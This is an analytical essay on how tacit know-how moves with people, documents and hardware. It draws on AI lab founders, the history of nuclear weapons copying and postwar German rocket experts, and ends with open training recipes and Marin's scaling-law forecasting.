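Founders who already know one another offer a better test of T. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, and several of them had worked together on GPT-3. Five years later, Anthropic has one of the strongest models in the world. But it has also raised billions of dollars and hired far more people than it started with, so its current success is weak evidence of what the founders brought from OpenAI.

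The French lab Mistral is a cleaner case because its first result came soon after its founding. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked on Meta's first Llama model, started the company in spring 2023 with Arthur Mensch of Google DeepMind. About five months later, it released a 7-billion-parameter model that beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in Mistral's own tests. A small group with shared experience clearly could rebuild a training system quickly. But the model was small, and Meta had published a good deal about Llama's recipe, so the founders needed less unwritten knowledge than they would have for a frontier run.

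Both companies have succeeded, and groups that left together and failed attract less attention. Groups also split up. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 with several former colleagues, including Luke Metz. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz had returned to OpenAI earlier in the year and then joined Meta in August. When one founder leaves, the group loses that person's judgment and part of the shared experience that made it more valuable than its members would be separately.

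### What one person can carry

The studies and the AI cases fit the view that much of a researcher's expertise belongs to the person and a smaller part to the team, though the employer's effect can outweigh both when the new employer is much poorer or richer than the old one.

| Knowledge | One person moves | A group moves together |
|---|---|---|
| A short insight, or a list of ideas that failed | Moves, as far as the person remembers it | Moves more completely, since members remember different parts |
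| Practiced judgment, such as when to stop a run | Mostly moves, but needs adjusting to new chips and software | The same |
| Skill with the old lab's private tools | Loses most of its value | Regains value only if the group rebuilds similar tools |
| Team knowledge, such as how data, optimizer and hardware specialists diagnose a failing run together | Stays behind | Moves if the people who worked together all come, and stay |

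The second row relies mainly on analogy. Surgeons and inventors kept much of their ability when their colleagues changed, but nobody has measured this for people who train language models.

The group that holds a team's knowledge is probably small. In the inventors' records, a death harmed the people who had worked directly with the inventor but not the rest of the firm. A rival may therefore be able to get a department's team knowledge by hiring only the few people who have completed difficult runs together. After 1945, the governments that wanted German rocket and aircraft experts had to decide how many people made up such a group.

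## Nuclear weapons: copying with the documents in hand

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave a courier for Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the atomic bomb that the laboratory was about to test. The Soviet physicists who used the description never worked with him. Britain started its own bomb project in 1947 and could consult Fuchs in person until his arrest in 1950. Both countries began by trying to copy the same American bomb, so comparing them is close to a natural experiment on what knowledge documents can pass on and what knowledge requires a person.

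### The uninvention argument

Many people believe that nobody can ever uninvent nuclear weapons. One group of American defense scholars compared their discovery with the discovery of fire. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, disagreed. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People can store and copy written knowledge, so once it has spread widely it is practically permanent. Unwritten skill lasts only as long as people practice it and teach it.
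2. Designing and making nuclear weapons takes unwritten skill as well as written knowledge.
3. New designers get that skill by working beside experienced ones and by checking their own predictions against real tests.
4. If the work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, nobody would be left to teach it.
5. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to develop the skill again, which might be no easier than it was originally.

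The weapons would then be "uninvented", but only in a qualified sense, because a country could still re-create them. Even with the old diagrams, though, it would be reinventing them rather than copying them. Modern archaeologists, for example, have taught themselves to make Stone Age flint tools but can't be sure they use the original methods.

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that some of this skill could be lost without disarmament, because a ban on testing would also interrupt the training of new designers. The loss of the know-how to make Fogbank was a small example of such a loss. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats fading skill as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with dismantling its institutions and its supply of materials.

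### What the designers knew

The argument depends almost entirely on whether the work needs unwritten skill. The physicists who planned Los Alamos didn't expect it to. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the article with small changes, recounts that in 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought three experienced theorists, and perhaps as many younger ones, could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some did work that the planners had meant to do elsewhere, but the two sociologists wrote in The Independent that many were doing engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

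MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories, keeping to unclassified matters. By then designers had computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, based on well-established physics. The programs were still approximations, and designers called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy of the explosion came within 25 percent of it. They used "judgment" to mean knowing which parts of a program to trust and what small changes in a weapon would do. One designer tried to put all this into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

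A newcomer to weapon design with a good background in physics needed about five years to become useful, and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. In the late 1980s the United States had about 50 good designers by one estimate and 70 by another. Senior designers taught younger ones by working with them and reviewing their calculations. The reviews were harsh. A Livermore designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a test, and that some men had cried over the response to theirs.

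Making the weapons took judgment too. Parts got nicked and scratched, and scrapping or fully testing every damaged one would have cost too much. The factories therefore asked the designers whether each defect mattered, and Livermore received 150 to 200 of these queries a month for every type of weapon.

The United States stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958. Interviewees remembered that designers relied more on their computer programs during the pause, and trusted them more as senior colleagues left. "Young folks really believe them if the old timers have left", one said. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how aging affected their weapons.

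These witnesses had a motive for stressing skill, since many opposed a permanent test ban and the decay of judgment was a good argument against one. But neither the minority who favored a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists, who had good reason to defend their programs, denied that judgment mattered. A bigger problem is that all but the oldest witnesses had worked only on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. Simpler weapons may need much less judgment, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge.

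### Two copies of one bomb

For simpler weapons, the best evidence is how long other countries took to build their first one. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

| Country | Project began | First atomic test | Years taken | Close contact with an earlier successful team | Tried to copy a design | Years from first atomic to first hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No | 7 |
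| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No sign of it | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No sign of it | 3 |

The Soviet team was already working on its own design when Fuchs's documents arrived, but decided that copying the American one was safer. Its scientific leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, and officials asked why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later wrote that the documents had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The physicists were also amateurs at industrial production, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer, General Dukhov, to run it. The finished bomb differed from the American one only in minor ways.

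Britain had trouble copying the bomb even though more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave the written records behind, but they wrote a working manual from memory that listed the bomb's parts and explained how it worked. Fuchs remembered the most, helped by papers he had removed. But the scientists had been spread across the laboratory, and for several tasks none of them had learned how the Americans made a part, only what it should be like. In 1944 British planners had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, reactors included. By the start of 1952 the program had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the bomb. The team never made the exact copy it had planned because it eventually changed the design, partly out of concern for the safety of the aircraft carrying the bomb.

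Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, despite having more personal contact with the original project. The most likely reason is that the British project had lower priority. Stalin gave his project whatever it needed, while other parts of the British state held on to skilled staff that the bomb project wanted. Britain also had less to spend on producing the nuclear material. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that people are more valuable than documents, but better evidence that twenty people from a laboratory of thousands can leave large gaps in knowledge. A company that hires a few researchers from a rival faces the same problem.

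Of the countries in the table that received help, China received the least. The Soviet Union promised it a prototype bomb, then broke the promise. Chinese scientists remembered the visiting Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". After the visitors left in 1960, the Chinese recovered useful data from papers the visitors had shredded.

### Livermore and Pakistan

The Livermore laboratory opened in September 1952 with a core of about forty people from Berkeley, half of them physicists who had just finished their doctorates. Those with clearance could read anything that Los Alamos had written. But few had designed a weapon, and because the staffs of the two laboratories disliked each other, it was harder to talk to people at Los Alamos than to read their reports. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed. The first left the tower that held the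 device standing. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb, a year later, released less than a tenth of the expected energy, and Livermore had no successful test until March 1955.

Livermore's failures show more about how far borrowed documents help with a new design than about how far they help in repeating an old one, because Livermore wasn't trying to copy Los Alamos. It deliberately tried something different from the weapons the documents described. Countries that stayed closer to known designs did better at first. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the first tests abroad all seem to have succeeded, and they count this as evidence against the strongest form of their own view.

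Pakistan is the better test of how much a borrowed design helps. According to American officials, China gave it the detailed plans of a bomb that had already worked in a Chinese test. Pakistan still needed several years to master one part of the design, and one official remarked that a cookbook doesn't mean "you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis adds that, if press reports are right, China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but that this did little to speed up the program. Both programs were secret, so these accounts rely on officials and reporters rather than records.

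### Was it skill or materials?

A skeptic can explain most of the table without mentioning skill. Every country in it had to produce its own nuclear material, which required enormous factories. Construction of the American reactors at Hanford employed 45,000 workers at its peak. A country that needs four years to build these factories will take at least four years to test a bomb, however good its designers are.

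MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody can tell from these histories how long design alone would have taken, and that urgency, money and equipment also affected the dates. Only Livermore, the laboratory that chose to experiment, could draw on an existing stock of material. The hydrogen bomb also counts against their argument, because three of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb did so faster than the Americans had. They conclude that unwritten skill matters more for a country's first bomb than for the later step.

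The testimony from inside the projects is harder to dismiss. Khariton's staff and the British team described trouble with manufacturing, assembly and testing that would have remained even if they had been given the fissile material. But some of that trouble may have arisen because the physicists lacked written knowledge of metallurgy or engineering that a specialist could have looked up. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the evidence favors tacit knowledge as the explanation, though they call this conclusion tentative because historians hadn't been asking the question.

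### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964, Livermore asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public literature. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country would be next to get the bomb. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The physicists had ordinary technical support, including computers, but could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing. James Frank, who edited the final report, explained that this was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The committee evidently thought that experts' reactions could reveal information that the physicists would not find in the public literature.

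The physicists finished a design after about three person-years of work, and in April 1967 the laboratory put it through a hypothetical test. People have cited the result ever since as proof that the secrets are gone. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, considers this conclusion unwarranted. Censors removed the passages that would settle whether the design worked. The surviving parts of the official critique include statements that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures and that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". Decades later Dobson recalled Frank telling him that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", but this recollection is weak evidence that the design worked.

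Documents published by the National Security Archive (2025) make an outright failure less likely than it seemed in 2012. A State Department notice from the time says that the physicists "succeeded in achieving a workable nuclear weapons design", and Frank opened the secret briefings on the experiment by calling it a success. However, Wellerstein's censored passages are still censored.

But a workable design on paper is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. The Soviet and British teams had a proven design from the start and struggled to make it, whereas nobody built anything in the Nth Country Experiment. The experiment's three physicists were also above average. Frank placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. He said at the briefings that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that passing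 on knowledge and understanding was much harder.

### Centrifuges and stolen plans

R. Scott Kemp of MIT makes a stronger case against skill as a lasting barrier. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) traces the history of 21 programs to build gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and draws on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. More than a dozen countries had developed the centrifuge independently. Kemp concludes in MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology gradually stopped being a barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering caught up with what the machine required. A country still has to know how to run a research program, and he thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, fell short there.

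MacKenzie and Spinardi had used Iraq to make nearly the opposite point. Iraq searched the literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs and bought a great deal of equipment from Western companies. It still had no bomb by 1991, after some fifteen years, and a shortage of skilled people held it back. An Israeli air raid in 1981 and then the Gulf War make it impossible to say how far Iraq would have got. Its experience suggests that buying the tools did not give it the skill. This is compatible with Kemp's histories, which suggest that countries with competent engineers can develop the skill for themselves.

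A.Q. Khan stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European fuel company, and Pakistan gave up its own simpler design to use them. Montgomery notes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Urenco had already abandoned the stolen design, and that the plans were incomplete and inaccurate and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and tolerances. He cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to develop its centrifuge, against an average of two for countries that developed simpler ones on their own. Missing know-how can't explain the whole gap, because the machines were different. Still, the theft led Pakistan to attempt a machine that its industry could not easily build.

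General training seems to have mattered more than contact with bomb designers. Carrigan found that successful programs almost never recruited foreign experts for important work. Instead, they sent their own scientists abroad to learn, usually in civilian nuclear laboratories, and then brought them home. For example, five South African laboratory heads had trained at Argonne.

The sociologist Benjamin Sims suggests why this can be enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat tacit knowledge mostly as something people carry and hand on, while Sims thinks people create it in their exchanges with each other. If he is right, a lone retired designer carries less of it than one might suppose, and a new group that argues and tests together can develop its own. This fits the Soviet project, whose physicists built a bomb without ever working with an American designer. Dennis says much the same of the Soviet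 and British projects, where tacit knowledge "didn't so much move as it was invented anew".

### Knowing that it can be done

Even without documents or people to learn from, copyists have the advantage of knowing that the weapon works. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare them to a child learning to ride a bicycle who has seen an older sibling ride, and so doesn't conclude after a few falls that riding is impossible.

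Governments changed their plans after seeing others succeed. The Soviet Union had only a modest research effort until 1945 and made the bomb its top priority after Hiroshima, though fear of the West also played a part. In France, many people thought only a superpower could build a bomb until Britain tested one in 1952. The hydrogen bomb may be the clearest example. Doubts about whether early designs could ever work had delayed the Americans, and countries that came later didn't have that worry.

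It also helps to know which approach worked. In 1945 the American government published a general history of its project that disclosed the two materials the project had produced, so later countries could put their money into one of them. The Soviet team, which had that history and Fuchs's documents, pursued fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

### A delay with a price

Dennis, writing in the CIA's journal, concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a nuclear program, but will probably make it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. He calls the lack a "show slower" instead of a showstopper. A country that has money, time and a civilian nuclear industry, and makes the bomb a priority, will be hard to stop, as North Korea showed. The delay is valuable because it gives other governments time to act.

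Dennis relies heavily on MacKenzie and Spinardi for his cases, so their accounts are not independent. His conclusion still fits the objections best, because it needs missing skill to explain only some of the four Soviet years and allows for Kemp's finding that competent countries eventually succeed. Nobody can quantify how much of the delay came from missing skill.

### What carries over to AI

Knowing that a thing is possible carries over best. Rivals could see from OpenAI's first reasoning model what to aim for.

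AI researchers also develop judgment much as the weapons designers did. The designers learned where a simulation went wrong by comparing it with rare, expensive tests, and researchers learn which small experiments give misleading results by watching a few large training runs. A lab that went a long time without a large run might start to trust its small experiments too much, as the designers did with their programs after 1958. A thief who used a stolen recipe as the starting point for a new model could fail as Livermore did.

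Manufacturing troubles account for much of the nuclear evidence, but they are the part that applies least to AI. Fuchs's documents described a bomb, and the Soviet Union still had to create an industry to make one. A stolen training program is a working part of the process, and it runs on chips that the thief may already own. A shortage of chips, like a shortage of nuclear material, will hold a rival back whatever its engineers know, and outsiders could easily mistake the delay for a lack of skill.

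Mistakes are also easier to study in AI. A nuclear explosion destroys the nearest instruments, and designers often got only a summary measurement that several theories could explain. AI engineers have their logs and checkpoints. An AI rival should therefore lose less time to missing judgment than a weapons program did.

But a short delay matters more in AI, because a recipe loses value as the field improves, whereas a bomb built a year late still worked. If the computation needed for a given level of performance still halves every eight months, then in the six months a rival takes to make a stolen recipe work, everyone else's computation needs will fall by about 40 percent. The uninvention argument hardly applies to AI, because it requires everyone in a field to stop work for decades.

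## German rocket and aircraft experts after 1945: moving the people

The Soviet physicists who copied the American bomb had a description of it but nobody they could question about it. In occupied Germany after May 1945, the four Allied powers could copy almost any document, ship home almost any machine, and question or hire the engineers. They chose different mixtures of documents, machines and people, which allows a rough comparison of what each was worth.

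### Paper by the ton

*Science, Technology, and Know-How* (O'Reagan, 2014), the dissertation that became the book *Taking Nazi Technology*, compares the American, British and French efforts. The American and British governments recruited engineers from industry, gave them uniforms and honorary ranks, and sent them into German factories to question the staff and copy papers. The engineers wrote reports for their whole industry at home. The main agencies were the American Field Information Agency, Technical (FIAT) and the British Intelligence Objectives Sub-committee (BIOS). By a British count at the end of 1946, Britain had sent about 10,000 investigators and the United States about 600. The investigations covered subjects from jet aircraft to butter-making machines.

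FIAT estimated that covering 67 plants would mean looking through 3 billion pages and copying 33 million, which would take about eleven years. The agencies scaled this back, but in late 1946 they still planned almost 13 million frames of microfilm, which would make a stack of paper 1.4 kilometers high if printed.

Few people could use the film. A reel might hold thousands of pages of German under a label that named only the industry, and some orders took more than a year to arrive. The head of one British processing unit guessed that at most 5 percent of the documents had real value for industry, and said that only an expert could tell which, because the titles didn't show it. When British officials complained that they couldn't find files through the American index, John Green, the American official in charge of publishing the reports, turned to Dorothy Gordon. She had built up the department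 in Washington and knew the history of practically every report, and much of the archive was usable only because she remembered what was in it.

The written reports fell short even though engineers wrote them for other engineers. American officials envied the British reports, for which BIOS put competing firms on the same team so that each would notice if another left out the interesting parts. But the textile company Courtaulds, which had already sent a team to a German plant at Dormagen, told BIOS that it could get the information it needed to build its own plant only from the Dormagen technicians. The Association of British Chemical Manufacturers wrote that "much of the 'know how' is impossible to put into words". From July 1946 British policy shifted from reports for a whole industry towards longer visits by single firms.

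The firms that made these complaints had a reason to call the reports inadequate, because a report helped their competitors as much as it helped them, while a private visit did not. The Soviet embassy apparently found the reports worth buying, since the head of FIAT estimated that it spent $400,000 a year on American and British ones. Better evidence comes from what companies later paid for. In the 1950s and early 1960s, international firms signed large numbers of "know-how agreements", usually alongside patent licenses and increasingly in place of them. O'Reagan thinks the experience in Germany was one of several causes of these agreements.

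Many reports disappointed readers simply because the Germans had little to teach. The trade journal *American Machinist* complained that fewer than one in ten FIAT reports contained data useful to American industry, and investigators in several fields came home convinced that American methods were better. Contact with German engineers would not have made those reports valuable. Some firms still benefited from knowing that something could be done. The American Smelting and Refining Company developed a product by a process unrelated to the German one, but said the German example had given it the confidence to start.

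Britain also hired some Germans for civilian industry through a committee chaired by Sir Charles Darwin. The chemical industry received 93 of them, including four in dyestuffs, and car making received eight. Trade unions kept German technicians off the factory floor, where British firms needed them most. These numbers are too small to show what hiring could have achieved.

French officials doubted from the start that scientists were much use away from their laboratories, and one report called relocated scientists "practically sterile". France therefore mostly left German institutes where they were. *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II* (Cassidy, 2019) describes French students training in them while German experts visited French industry. The Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine (2021), summarizing an interview with O'Reagan, calls this approach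 fruitful. His dissertation more cautiously suggests that the policy may have failed in its immediate aim of controlling German science while helping the two countries cooperate later.

The Soviet Union shipped whole factories east. Some of the equipment rusted in rail depots, and Cassidy notes that many of the buildings went unbuilt for lack of blueprints. So documents mattered much to those who had the hardware, even though British firms with documents found that they needed people.

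### Von Braun's team goes to America

The greatest prize was the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, which could carry a warhead about 240 kilometers. Wernher von Braun's engineers had developed it at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. Concentration camp prisoners built the missiles in underground tunnels, where thousands died. Mick points out in *Serving Two Dictators* that leading members of the rocket program had explicitly asked for prisoner labor, though the team denied responsibility after the war.

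The American Joint Chiefs of Staff set up Project Overcast on July 20, 1945, to bring German specialists to the United States. After protests over employing former enemies, the project became Paperclip in March 1946, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip*. The first plan allowed for 350 people, with up to 100 for the Army's rocket branch, according to the blog Weapons and Warfare. *What Was Operation Paperclip* puts the final total for all fields at roughly 1,600.

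Peenemünde had employed thousands, so the limit of 100 forced the Army to choose the people it most needed, with von Braun's help. The group included specialists in engines, guidance, aerodynamics and testing who already knew how to work together. The Army also had parts for dozens of V-2s and the team's own files, and it launched its first V-2 in New Mexico in April 1946. Britain had borrowed some of the Germans and launched three German rockets from the North Sea coast in October 1945, but it did not have to make anything new.

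For the next five years the team in America had little money for new designs and spent much of its time on captured V-2s. Its own missile, the Redstone, first flew in 1953, and a rocket based on it launched the first American satellite in January 1958. By then the same people had been in the country for more than twelve years. The delay came mainly from how much the Army was willing to spend and what it asked the team to build.

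### The Soviet copy

Most of the leading designers had gone to the Americans. The Soviet Union found Helmut Gröttrup, a senior Peenemünde engineer, and put him in charge of hundreds of Germans in its occupation zone. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, their main job was to produce a full set of V-2 drawings and restart production. Using people to replace the missing documents worked, and the restored line was producing missiles in 1946.

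On May 13, 1946, Stalin signed a secret decision to move the work and the experts to the Soviet Union. On the night of October 21–22, soldiers and officials put some 2,300 German specialists and their families on trains without warning. Mick counts around 3,000 specialists taken between 1945 and 1947, in fields including rockets, aviation, optics and nuclear research. Almost all had technical training, but only a minority had a university degree, so the Soviets evidently wanted practical experience as well as scientific talent.

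Much of the rocket group went to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake northwest of Moscow. *The Forgotten Rocketeers* (Kokonos and Johnson, 2019) describes what followed. The first V-2 launch on Soviet soil, on October 18, 1947, used a rocket made of German parts. At least one of the early rockets went 180 kilometers off course, and the program relied on the German guidance specialists to find out why. A Soviet-made copy, the R-1, flew in 1948 but did not work fully until 1950. By then its range and accuracy were too poor for it to be much use as a weapon.

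The Soviet engineers had the missile, the drawings and several hundred people who knew it, but they still needed about five years to make a good copy. They had to produce every part in Soviet factories from Soviet materials. *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)* (Harrison, 2000) cites Ulrich Albrecht's finding that such copying usually required a major research effort and usually failed without adaptation.

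The Germans had little influence over any of this. Mick describes them as strangers whom the authorities confined to their laboratories and factories and kept as far as possible from Soviet life. They had lost the say over technical goals that they had in Germany. As Soviet engineers became more capable, officials kept the Germans away from the newest research.

Gröttrup's group designed a missile called the G-4, or R-14, to carry a nuclear warhead from an underground silo to Western Europe. It steered by swiveling its nozzles. Gröttrup did not know that his design was competing with a Soviet one, the R-3. Officials judged the German design better but never built it. Gröttrup asked to go home in 1950 and got permission in 1953. Other rocket specialists had begun to leave in 1951, and the last Germans, who worked on guidance and radar, stayed until 1958.

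The Soviets drew on the German experts until they had learned enough themselves. This limited the knowledge the Germans could take home, but it also wasted some of their skill, because designers who never see a design built get no feedback on it. The Americans let von Braun's group keep testing its own rockets, so the group's judgment improved.

### Brandner's engines

Soviet aircraft designers gave a German group more freedom. Ferdinand Brandner, an Austrian engineer from the German company Junkers, led the German engine specialists at a plant in Kuibyshev, now Samara. They worked on turboprops, in which a gas turbine drives a propeller. Turboprops burned less fuel than the jets of that time, so they suited a bomber that had to reach America and return.

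The group developed a wartime Junkers design into a working engine of about 5,000 horsepower. Andrei Tupolev needed engines more than twice as powerful for his new bomber, the Tu-95. The first prototype flew in 1952 with smaller engines joined in pairs, and crashed in 1953 after an engine failure. A single engine of about 12,000 horsepower replaced each pair. It flew on the second prototype in 1955, after Brandner and most of his colleagues had gone home. Russia still flies bombers with engines descended from it.

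Unlike the rocket designers, whose G-4 was never built, the Germans at Kuibyshev worked beside Soviet engineers on an engine that the air force urgently wanted. Their contribution is still hard to measure. Brandner told the story in his memoirs, while the engine's Soviet name, NK-12, comes from the initials of Nikolai Kuznetsov, who ran the design bureau.

France made a similar exception to its doubts about moving scientists when it took on Hermann Oestrich and a group of his BMW colleagues. They developed the Atar jet engine, which later powered the Mirage III fighter. Both groups moved largely intact, and their host countries paid for their engines through to production.

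Hardware could also be enough to transfer a technology. Britain sold the Soviet Union Rolls-Royce jet engines in 1946 and 1947. Soviet engineers copied them for the MiG-15 fighter without a resident British team, although some of the engineers had visited Rolls-Royce. They had a finished engine to take apart and test, and their own industry was already trying to build jets.

### Were the Germans decisive?

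Kokonos and Johnson argue that German work let the Soviet Union catch up with the United States in rocketry and briefly pass it. Their best evidence comes from Boris Chertok, a Soviet rocket engineer who worked with the Germans and acknowledged that they had saved years of design and development. Official Soviet histories left the Germans out, so Chertok had little reason to exaggerate their part. Kokonos and Johnson also point to the high pay and private homes the rocket specialists received. This is weaker evidence, because a government that has taken engineers by force may need to pay them well to get useful work from them.

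In his history, Harrison gives the Soviet hosts more credit. Soviet groups had worked on rockets since the 1920s and tested a liquid-fueled one in 1933. By 1941 the country led the world in the small solid-fueled rockets that armies fire in salvoes. But Stalin's purges of 1936 to 1938 had wrecked the leadership of the research institutes. Sergei Korolev, the future head of the missile program, went to a labor camp in 1938 and got out only in 1944. Men like Korolev had the absorptive capacity to understand what they found in Germany. Harrison quotes the historian David Landes: "good innovators make good imitators". He also thinks the Germans' special achievement was showing that a big, long-range missile was possible.

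The later record fits Harrison's account better. By 1949 the Soviet engineers had the R-2, a longer-range missile with a different concept. The first intercontinental missile, the R-7, flew successfully in August 1957. The few Germans who remained by then had no access to the newest work, though some scholars see parts of the G-4 in the R-7. Harrison attributes the size of Soviet rockets to the weight of Soviet bombs, which only a very powerful missile could carry. The Americans waited for lighter warheads and built smaller rockets. The R-7's power then gave the Soviet Union an early advantage in space, which had little to do with whether its German experts were better than the Americans'.

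The American case points the same way. The United States had the best of the Peenemünde team, but its first intercontinental missile, the Atlas, came from the aircraft company Convair. Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun's "Rocket Team" and America's Military-Industrial Complex* also describes early intelligence reports that questioned whether the team's members were the best available and whether German science was relevant to American research.

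The Germans probably saved both countries several years on their first large missiles and much less on each later one. This estimate is a judgment, because nobody can measure how long the work would have taken without them. Money and priorities affected when the missiles were ready at least as much.

| Case | Papers | Hardware | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British civilian industry | Reports and microfilm | Some machines | Few hires, many short visits | Generally disappointing, according to a speaker in Parliament in 1953 |
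| Soviet removal of factories | Often no blueprints | Whole plants | Sometimes the staff | Many never rebuilt |
| American rockets | The team's own files | Parts for dozens of V-2s | More than 100 from one team, kept together | V-2 launch in 1946, Redstone in 1953 |
| Soviet rockets | Drawings that the Germans remade | Restored production line | Several hundred, isolated | V-2 launch in 1947, usable copy by 1950 |
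| Soviet turboprops | Wartime Junkers designs | German factory equipment | A German group beside Soviet engineers | Engine for the Tu-95 |

The cases differ in too many ways to rank papers, hardware and people by importance. The successful projects had all three, and their hosts wanted one particular product enough to fund it for several years. By contrast, the British program gave thousands of firms a little information about many subjects.

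Keeping a team together helped but was not essential. The Soviet rocket program succeeded with the less celebrated half of the Peenemünde team because it had able engineers of its own to take over. The group would have mattered more to a host without such engineers, much as the star analysts who changed banks did better when colleagues came with them. Just over a hundred people out of thousands were enough to carry on von Braun's work, though they needed American companies and soldiers to do the rest.

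In a short article about the book, O'Reagan argues that governments today should worry less about leaked USB drives and more about building relationships with foreign scientists. But his evidence is about factories, which readers had to build from a report. Stolen training code is closer to the Rolls-Royce engine, which a competent buyer could run, take apart and copy.

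## Whether open tools, standard recipes and AI agents are removing the tacit part

Soviet engineers could copy the Rolls-Royce engine because they already had background from their own industry's attempts to build jets. Much of the background needed to train a language model is now free, and AI agents can do some of the work. The unwritten part of model building may therefore be shrinking, as it did for PCR once manufacturers built the technician's skill into a machine.

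### Old lore in print

Hugging Face's Ultra-Scale Playbook is a free manual on dividing a training run among many chips. It took more than six months to produce and draws on over 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. It comes with two programs, one for learning and one for real training runs.

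Staff at companies such as OpenAI had learned these things over several large training runs, and rivals made them generous offers. The offers continued after the manual came out in early 2025, and Meta began its hiring drive within months. But recruits also know their old lab's secrets, so the offers don't show that rivals were paying for hands-on experience.

Marin has gone further in replacing skill with procedure. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how a single researcher guided Marin's 32-billion-parameter model through loss spikes in 2025. The project then joined the nonprofit Open Athena and grew from one full-time employee to ten. Since then, according to Marin co-founder Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), the goal has been to turn everything that had depended on "improvisation and heroics" into science and infrastructure. The project "barely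 missed a beat" when Hall was absent from the preparations for its largest run because of a vacation and then a long fever.

### How Marin forecasts a training run

The procedure relies on scaling laws. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains that the loss falls predictably, along a power-law curve, as a model's size, its training data and the computation grow. Marin's version is called Delphi. Marin built it in these steps:

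1. Write rules that turn a budget of computation into a complete model configuration, so that nobody tunes each size by hand. The learning rate, for example, falls with the amount of text raised to the power 0.3, so 16 times as much text cuts it to 44 percent of its old value. A method called Hyperball holds each weight matrix at its starting length, which leaves no weight decay to choose.
2. Train small models at several budgets, starting at 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. At each budget, try several ways of dividing the computation between a larger model and more text.
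3. Fit a curve to the results. The fit stops at about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, which pays for a model with 6.7 billion parameters and 7 billion tokens.
4. Extend the curve to a much larger budget and publish the predicted loss before training starts.
5. Train the large model and compare.

A common form for the curve is L = AC^(−α) + E, where L is the loss, C is the computation, E is the loss that no amount of computation removes, and A and α come from the fit. In an invented example, three small runs, each with ten times the computation of the one before, reach losses of 3.500, 3.089 and 2.762. The first tenfold increase cuts the loss by 0.411 and the second by 0.327, about 80 percent as much. If each further tenfold increase brings about 80 percent of the previous drop, a run 300 times larger than the third should reach about 2.21.

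The losses from the small runs have to be very accurate for this to work. Rounding those three losses to two decimal places moves the forecast to 2.19, an error of nearly 1 percent. Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, was within 0.2 percent of the final loss.

Forecasting benchmark scores takes an extra step, because small models score near chance even while they are improving. Marin therefore forecasts a smoother quantity, such as the probability the model gives to the right answer, and converts it to a score using a curve fitted to other models.

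Marin then moved to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. One had 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active for any token, and another, called Snowball, had 67 billion, with 2 billion active. According to Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, both finished within 1 percent of their target loss and had no loss spikes. A 1 percent difference can matter, since in the invented example the same recipe would finish 1 percent above the forecast loss if it used about a quarter less computation.

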